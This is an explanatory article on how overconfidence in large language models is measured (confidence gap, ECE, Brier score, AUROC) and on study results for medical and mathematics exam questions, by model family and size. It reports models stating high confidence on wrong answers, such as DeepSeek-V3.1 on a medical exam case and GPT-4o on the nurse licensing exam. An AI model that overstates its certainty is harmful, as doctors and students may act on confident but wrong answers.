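# Overconfidence of large language models on medical and mathematical questions, and whether size alone fixes it

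## What calibration is and how overconfidence is measured

A large language model's answers convey some degree of confidence, either in their wording or as a number. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Researchers often measure overconfidence on exam questions because exams have answer keys, and many of the exams are in medicine and mathematics.

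In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from a medical licensing exam. A 50-year-old man has had six months of worsening abdominal pain, vomiting and diarrhea, with weight loss and swollen feet. An endoscopy shows enlarged folds in the stomach lining, and a biopsy shows wasting of the acid-producing cells. The correct cause is a proliferation of mucus-producing cells. DeepSeek-V3.1 replied that it was "fairly confident" the case was pernicious anemia, "most likely" from an autoimmune attack on the acid-producing cells. This answer was wrong and was not one of the four options. People attach a probability of 0.76 to "fairly confident" and 0.85 to "most likely", according to figures compiled in the paper, so a reader would expect an answer worded like this to be right about four times in five.

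An accuracy score counts this answer as one error, and would do the same if the model had called it a guess. The difference matters to a doctor or a student, because people check guesses and tend to act on confident answers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "being right" from "knowing you are right". Confident errors like the stomach case also appear in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a high confidence score (8 or above) on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

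### The models and the question sets

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so an 8B model has eight billion. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. All later training is post-training, including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to reward correct final answers, which suits mathematics well. A model's confidence can be a number it writes, the probability it assigns internally to its answer, or the share of its repeated answers that agree. The same formulas apply to all three.

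The stomach question comes from MedQA, a multiple-choice set built from professional medical board exams (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). MedQA has 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese. The best method tested in that paper got 36.7% of the English test questions right. MedMCQA, also multiple-choice, is larger, with about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects according to *Medmarks* (2026). Its questions come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022, *MedMCQA*).

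In mathematics the usual starting point is MATH, a set of 12,500 high school competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced. Each problem has a single final answer that a program can compare with the key. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), the test portion has 5,000 problems, and the sources of MATH include the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AMC are multiple-choice contests for school students, run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Students who excel there go on to the AIME, a three-hour exam with 15 questions, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA sets two versions of the AIME a year, for a total of 30 questions.

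The answer format affects how overconfident a model can be at a given stated confidence. A blind guess is right 25% of the time on a four-option question and 0.1% of the time on an AIME question. A model that guesses blindly and reports 50% confidence is therefore 25 points too confident on the four-option question and about 50 points too confident on the AIME question.

### The confidence gap

Calibration is older than language models. Weather forecasters and psychologists studied it first, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, brought it to wide attention in machine learning. They write perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence *p* between 0 and 1:

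$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No real system is perfectly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were poorly calibrated, and that calibration worsened as the networks grew deeper and wider. This was early evidence against the idea that size fixes overconfidence.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 exam questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, and 51 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with 85% confidence, and 24 are right.

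| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| All answers (mean 0.91) | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The simplest measure is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. With *N* answers, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i* and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

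$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)$$

Mean confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.85) / 100 = 0.91. Accuracy is (51 + 24) / 100 = 0.75. The gap is 0.16, or 16 percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found mean stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across 11 models and several question sets, a gap of 9 points. The gap varied widely. The models were too confident on hard material such as law school logic puzzles, and most were not confident enough on easy science questions.

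Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. This limit matters for any comparison between models. If a model reports a confidence of 1 on every question, its gap equals its error rate. If its successor does the same but makes half as many errors, the gap halves too, although nothing about the model's confidence has improved. Some real models come close to this limit. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on Spanish residency exams held before the model's release. Mean confidence was 0.988 and accuracy 0.756, so the gap was 0.232 out of a possible 0.244.

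### Expected calibration error

Because the gap is an average over all answers, overconfidence in one place can offset underconfidence in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this, at least in part, by comparing confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers. The usual recipe divides the scale from 0 to 1 into *M* equal intervals, called bins, and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. If bin *m* holds $n_m$ answers,

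$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

where $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the mean confidence and the accuracy within the bin. With ten bins, the 95% answers of the example fall between 0.9 and 1.0 and the 85% answers between 0.8 and 0.9. The first bin contributes 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The second contributes 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. ECE is 0.16.

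Researchers often plot the same information as a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and both groups in the example lie below it.

A variant called adaptive calibration error (ACE) moves the edges of the bins so that every bin holds the same number of answers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, proposed it, originally with a further average over all the possible answers. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, use the simpler form that suits a single stated confidence:

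$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

With five bins of 20, three bins in the example hold answers given at 95% confidence and two hold answers given at 85%. If the right answers at each confidence level are spread evenly, the first three bins have 17 right each and the other two have 12. ACE is then (3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.25) / 5, again 0.16.

The agreement between these figures and the confidence gap follows from the formulas. The gap is the weighted sum of the same bin differences with their signs left on:

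$$|\text{gap}| = \Bigl|\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The two are equal when the errors in all bins have the same sign. This was almost exactly the case on the Spanish exams. On exam papers from before its release, Qwen3-8B had a mean confidence of 0.913 and an accuracy of 0.616, a gap of 0.297, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report an ECE of 0.297.

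*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves an equivalent result in a form that is useful for thinking about errors. ECE is at least the size of the difference between two products. The first is the mean confidence on wrong answers multiplied by the error rate, and the second is the mean doubt (1 minus confidence) on right answers multiplied by accuracy. The first product minus the second always equals the confidence gap. In the example, confidence on wrong answers averages 0.886 and doubt on right answers averages 0.082, so the difference is 0.886 × 0.25 − 0.082 × 0.75 = 0.16.

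The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated. Suppose that, in the example, all 40 answers given with 85% confidence are right and the other 60 are unchanged. Accuracy rises to 0.91, equal to mean confidence, so the gap is zero. The model is now underconfident on the 40 answers and overconfident on the 60, and these errors cancel in the gap. They don't cancel in ECE, which is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.12.

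ECE has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) make this point in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, as do Michael and colleagues, who therefore report the gap alongside ECE. Boie and colleagues read an ECE of 0.10 as meaning confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. This is correct if all of the calibration error is overconfidence, since the error rate must then be at least 0.10, but it does not follow if part of the calibration error is underconfidence.

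### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in an answer and its outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, a right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 85% the figures are 0.0225 and 0.7225. The total is 51 × 0.0025 + 9 × 0.9025 + 24 × 0.0225 + 16 × 0.7225 = 20.35, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of about 0.20. The 25 wrong answers account for nearly all of the score.

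ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, prefer this score because it is a proper scoring rule, one on which honest reporting gets the best expected result. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². That expression is smallest at *p* = *q*, so a model gains nothing by inflating or deflating its confidence.

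But the Brier score combines calibration with other things. If the answers are grouped so that all those in a group have the same confidence, the score splits into three parts. The first is the squared calibration error, here 0.60 × 0.10² + 0.40 × 0.25² = 0.031. The second depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The third, which is subtracted, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and is 0.60 × 0.10² + 0.40 × 0.15² = 0.015. Together they give 0.2035, as before. Someone who answers four-option questions at random and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline. That is better than the score of the model in the example, even though the model is right three times as often.

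Published Brier scores also come in two forms, one computed from a single answer and one that adds up the squared errors over all the answer options. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues use the second, and Gemma-3-27B scores 0.472 on the exams from before its release. For a model this confident, that is about double what the single-answer formula would give.

The last measure concerns only the ordering of the answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

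$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 75 right and 25 wrong answers, which make 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 51 × 16 = 816 pairs, and the two are equal in 51 × 9 + 24 × 16 = 843 pairs. Counting each tie as half a pair, AUROC is (816 + 421.5) / 1,875 = 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The nurse exam figures for GPT-4o, reduced to "high" and "not high", give an AUROC of about 0.53. The full scores might separate right from wrong somewhat better, but accepting every high-confidence answer would have let through 67 of the 71 errors.

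AUROC is necessary because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its errors. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a program that always reports 50% on a two-way choice and is right half the time. Similarly, if the model in the exam example reported 75% on all 100 answers, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy and its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong. A person with time to check 40 answers would have to pick them at random and would find 10 errors on average. In the original example, that person could check the 85% group and find 16 of the 25 errors.

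| Confidence on the two groups | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85, as first given | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 and 0.60, each group's accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The first and third rows have the same AUROC because the order of the answers is the same. Lowering every confidence by a fixed amount can likewise reduce ECE without changing AUROC. Something close to this happened with MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B that Google trained further on medical material. Over eight Spanish exams, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that its mean confidence was 0.047 lower than the original's and its ECE was 0.026 lower. The change in AUROC was 0.002 (95% interval −0.025 to +0.028), so the medical model was less overconfident but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

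*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when most answers are right. A model that reports 95% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05, but an AUROC of 0.5. This matters in practice because current models get about 90% of questions right on some medical exams.

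### Binning and small samples

ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and there is no agreed way to draw them. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) report in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that fifteen equal intervals are the most common choice. Zeng and colleagues use ten, and Michael and colleagues use ten plus an extra bin for answers at exactly 100% confidence.

ECE can depend heavily on the number of bins. In the altered example, with its 40 right answers at 85%, ECE was 0.12 with ten bins. It drops to zero with five, because the 95% and 85% answers then share the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.91. Nixon and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation, which is more likely with language models because their stated confidence is clustered. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate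 Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, report that it typically lies between 80 and 100, often in steps of 5. Most of the ten bins are then nearly empty, and two or three determine the result. The argument for ACE is that its equal-count bins spread the answers out.

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but contain fewer answers, so the measured accuracy in each bin can differ more from its true value by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model, whose true error was zero, and found that ECE with 15 bins was systematically well above zero across a million samples of 200 answers each. This upward bias was largest for the best-calibrated models. With unlimited data, ECE can instead be too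 low, because binning hides some of the error. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins less biased than equal-width ones. When they used standard ECE to choose a correction method for each of ten image classifiers, they got the best method for three, compared with seven when they used their own estimator.

One year of the AIME has only 30 questions, so ACE can be well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model answers all 30 with confidence close to 75% on each, and an analyst computes ACE with ten bins. Each bin holds three answers, so its accuracy can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The expected distance between a bin's accuracy and 0.75 is 0.21, so ACE would also average 0.21. With all 30 answers in a single bin, it would still average about 0.06.

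Zeng and colleagues pool two years of the AIME and run each question five times, which gives 300 answers. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but there are still only 60 different questions. Their largest errors, such as an ECE of 0.76 for Qwen2.5-14B, are far greater than chance could produce, but some of the 0.136 they report for DeepSeek-R1 may be an artifact of the sample.

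The confidence gap avoids the bias because it keeps its sign, so lucky and unlucky results offset each other on average. It is still noisy. For the same calibrated model on 30 questions, the gap has a standard error of about 0.08, so a gap anywhere between −0.16 and +0.16 would not be surprising. A five-point difference between two models on a single year's AIME is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

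## Three ways to read a model's confidence

A model's confidence can be measured by the number it states, the probability it assigns to its tokens, or the agreement among its repeated answers. These measures often give different results for the same answer, and they require different amounts of computation and different levels of access to the model.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and its confidence in a single prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told models to answer and then rate their confidence as an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). A program reads the integer from the reply and divides it by 100. In a pilot where they did not require an integer, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

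In a two-turn prompt, the model answers first, and a new message then asks for its confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the wording "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and instructs the model to write nothing else. Some researchers ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and others ask for a phrase instead of a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offers seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and gives them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67.

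Stated confidence works with any model that accepts text, and it is cheap. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that, on short classification tasks, an answer with a stated number cost 1.7 times as much as the answer alone. But models use only a few of the available numbers, most of them high, and the numbers can change with the prompt.

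### Token probability

On a multiple-choice question, the prompt can end with "Answer:" so that the next token is an option letter. If the model gives B the highest probability, 0.82, then B is its answer and 0.82 is its confidence.

A longer answer has many tokens. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, each given the question and the tokens before it:

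$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.36 and a 200-token answer about 0.00004. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the result still depends on wording. Suppose a model is certain of a diagnosis and has four equally likely ways of phrasing it. Each phrasing has a probability of only 0.25, although the probability of the diagnosis is 1.

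The problem is worse when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of a chain of reasoning *r* followed by an answer *a* to question *q* splits into two factors:

$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The factor $P(r \mid q)$ is tiny for any long chain of reasoning, because the model could have written the same argument in many other ways. The factor $P(a \mid q, r)$ avoids this problem, but it takes the reasoning as given. If the reasoning concludes that option C is correct, the model will nearly always answer "C", whether or not the argument is sound. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models were more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger when the option was wrong.

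A variant known as P(True) shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the reply "True":

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

This reduces any answer to a single token but requires a second query. Reading the probability of the answer itself needs no extra query. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Many commercial services withhold them, and Merdjanovska and colleagues name OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples.

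### Sample agreement

Sample agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer. The analyst asks a question several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten replies are B, the confidence in B is 0.7. The temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, must be above zero so that the replies can vary.

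Option letters and whole-number AIME answers are easy to group. Free-text diagnoses are harder because different words can name the same condition, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A second language model can group them, or a program can convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the embeddings are.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group *k*,

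$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when all replies agree and rises as they spread out, up to ln 4 = 1.39 for four options. Ten replies split seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80, while a split of seven, one, one and one gives 0.94, although the largest share is 0.7 in both cases. Entropy is not a probability, so an analyst must convert it before computing ECE. Dividing by 1.39 and subtracting from 1 turns 0.80 into a confidence of 0.42, far below the 0.7 from simple agreement on the same ten replies. AUROC does not need this conversion, because it depends only on how the answers rank.

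Grouping answers by meaning solves the wording problem, because different phrasings of one diagnosis count as the same answer, as do different chains of reasoning that reach one result. The method needs no access to internal probabilities, but each sample is a full answer, so ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. That is a lot for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer.

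Measuring confidence by agreement between samples fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Ten identical wrong answers give a confidence of 1. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes this overconfidence in OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models. Their samples agreed more often than their low accuracy on the study's clinical problems justified. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

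### Comparisons on clinical questions

Savage and colleagues compared the three signals in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2025. They used 418 MedQA questions with the options removed, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 scenarios of their own. Physicians graded the free-text answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. For stated confidence, the researchers showed the model its answer in a second turn and had it score the answer from 0 to 100. For token probability, they took either the average or the minimum over the answer. For sample agreement, they compared 15 replies using either GPT-4 or embeddings.

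Sample agreement was generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 on diagnosis, depending on the model, and 0.56 to 0.75 on treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that treatment is harder because several options may be partly right. But stated confidence did better than sample agreement for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probability did better for Llama 2 on treatment. Token probability did better than stated confidence in the two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but worse in the two newer ones. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability did better than stated confidence even with GPT-4o, but they used multiple-choice questions, where answering with a single letter avoids the wording problem.

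The calibration results are harder to interpret. Embedding similarities clustered between 0.8 and 1.0 and matched accuracy poorly, which is unsurprising, since a similarity of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right. Agreement as counted by GPT-4 was much better calibrated, and token probability was about as good. Stated confidence was better calibrated than embedding similarity but worse than the other two, and it was almost always too high. However, Savage and colleagues assessed calibration only where AUROC on diagnosis reached 0.7. Token probability met that threshold only with GPT-3.5, and stated confidence only with GPT-4, so comparing their calibration mixes differences between signals with differences between models.

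*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) extended the comparison to ten newer open models and 1,810 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover eleven specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy, and six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other. The models wrote free-form answers that included an option letter. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence using the average token probability and the probability of the whole text, both from a single pass, as well as the confidence the model stated in a second turn and semantic entropy across ten samples.

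Semantic entropy had the best combination of low ECE and high AUROC. Most of the single-pass results were poor on both. Testoni and Calixto present this comparison as a scatter plot and give exact figures only for semantic entropy. Their appendix also says that they left stated confidence out, although the main text plots and discusses it, so their evidence on that signal deserves less weight. These are the semantic entropy results at a temperature of 1:

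| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
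| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

DeepSeek-R1-70B has the best AUROC and the worst ECE. The smallest model gets most questions wrong, yet it separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the 70B Llama models. Results also differ between subjects in ways the averages don't show. In the main experiment, at a temperature of 0.6, OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and AUROC there. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

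Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that takes less compute than semantic entropy because it needs only one answer per question. For the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, they counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. They then fitted a regression on 40% of the dataset to predict from these counts whether an answer was right. On the rest, it performed almost as well as semantic entropy, although for s1.1-32B it helped little in the less common specialties.

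### How the ranking of models depends on signal and prompt

In Testoni and Calixto's comparison, larger models generally had more reliable confidence, but the advantage of size was smaller when confidence was measured by semantic entropy than when the models stated it. Two studies that each used a different one of these signals could therefore reach different conclusions about size.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE for three model families on MMLU, a multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence in all four options of each question, so their values are not comparable with ECE for chosen answers only. For example, a model that gave every option 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.70, because only one option in four is right.

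| Model | Option letter | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Qwen3 30B is better calibrated than Llama 3.1 8B on both token-probability signals but worse on both stated-confidence signals. The effect of size also depends on the signal. Comparisons within each family show that the larger model has the lower ECE in all three families when the signal is the probability of the option letter, but in only two when it is a stated percentage and one when it is a stated phrase.

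The prompt also affects measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answers twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a phrase. A two-turn prompt, which leaves the answer in the model's own turn, can therefore give a different confidence score from a prompt that pastes the answer into a new question.

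Small changes of wording seem to matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), two phrasings of the request gave closely correlated confidence numbers (0.84 to 0.88) for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the prompt changed, though less so in models with 32B parameters or fewer. Closely correlated numbers can still differ in calibration. If one prompt gave numbers exactly 10 points higher than another, the correlation would be perfect, but the confidence gap would differ by 10 points.

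Changing the scale can also change the measured error. When Dai and Wang replaced a 0–100 scale with a 0–20 scale, the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054. Most of this drop came from the binning, because with equal-count bins ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

Sampling settings similarly affect agreement. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best calibration in about half the specialties at a temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, its ECE was the highest of the ten models, although the overall ranking changed little.

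A claim that one model is better calibrated than another is incomplete unless it specifies the confidence signal and the prompt, as well as the temperature if the signal is sample agreement. The same is true of a claim that larger models are better calibrated, which is more convincing if it holds for several signals.

### Whether stated numbers reflect an inner estimate

One objection to stated confidence is that the numbers reflect a habit of using the scale more than any estimate of being right. There is good evidence of such a habit. On a set of film-review sentences, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half its answers came with exactly 95%. Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, and between 9% and 21% of replies, depending on the model, fell clearly outside that range. (Some of their accuracy figures look implausibly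 low, such as 78% for GPT-5.2 on grade-school arithmetic problems, so their exact numbers deserve caution.)

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), however, provides evidence that a model's stated confidence carries information about its answer that token probability does not. The researchers recorded the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B just after it had answered a trivia question, before the request for a confidence rating. They then replaced these activations with ones from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities of the answer explained 10%.

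Both findings can be true. A model may form some estimate of whether it is right and then express it through a narrow set of high numbers. Its stated confidence would still partly rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, but the numbers would be too high. Finer numbers alone do not correct this. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, so a first digit with a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8 counts as 8.7. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 on each of four datasets. But average ECE barely moved, from 0.235 to 0.234, and AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

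Despite this objection, the stated number matters because users see it. A doctor who reads "95% confident" in a chat window can't see token probabilities and is unlikely to ask the same question ten times. If the number is too high, it misleads the doctor whether it came from a habit or from a mistaken estimate. The objection is stronger when software uses the confidence to decide which answers a person should check, because no one needs to see the number and the developer can choose whichever signal best identifies errors.

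## Results on medical exam questions by model family and size

Most models tested on medical exam questions are overconfident. Within a family, larger models usually have lower calibration error, but they are often little better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. These models came out between 2023 and the first half of 2026, so the results do not extend to the frontier models of late 2026.

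### Six commercial models on MedMCQA

Boie and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin compared six commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They drew 100 MedMCQA questions at random from each of 20 specialties, 2,000 in all. Each model answered in the role of an experienced physician and explained its choice. The researchers then repeated the question and the answer in a new prompt and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that putting the answer in the user's message may have lowered the scores somewhat.

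The figures are averages over the 20 specialties. The last column shows how much ECE varied between specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Standard deviation of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.063 |

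Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy and fifth in calibration, with an error rate of 9.6% and an ECE of 0.094. If a model is never underconfident, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, and the two are equal only if it states 100% confidence on every question. Gemini 2.5 was near that limit, so it probably stated close to 100% nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more errors (11.4%), but its ECE was only about half its error rate.

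The difference of 0.003 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance also contributes to every ECE in the table. On a sample of that size, a perfectly calibrated model that assigned 90% confidence to each answer would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all its answers fell in one bin, and about 0.04 if they were split evenly among three. Those values are large relative to an ECE of 0.060, but less so relative to one of 0.127.

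OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are smaller versions of GPT-5. Boie and colleagues conclude that scaling improved calibration within this family, and they suggest that shrinking a model may harm its calibration faster than its accuracy. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini fits this suggestion, because accuracy fell by 2.5 points while ECE rose by almost half. The step from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano does not fit, because accuracy fell by another 4 points and ECE hardly changed. GPT-5-nano made about a third more errors than GPT-5-mini but had nearly the same ECE, so it probably stated lower confidence.

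Even a model that is only ever overconfident can have an ECE of 0.10 without giving any wrong answers with high confidence. For example, it could state 60% confidence on every question and be right half the time. This is another problem with Boie and colleagues' interpretation of an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

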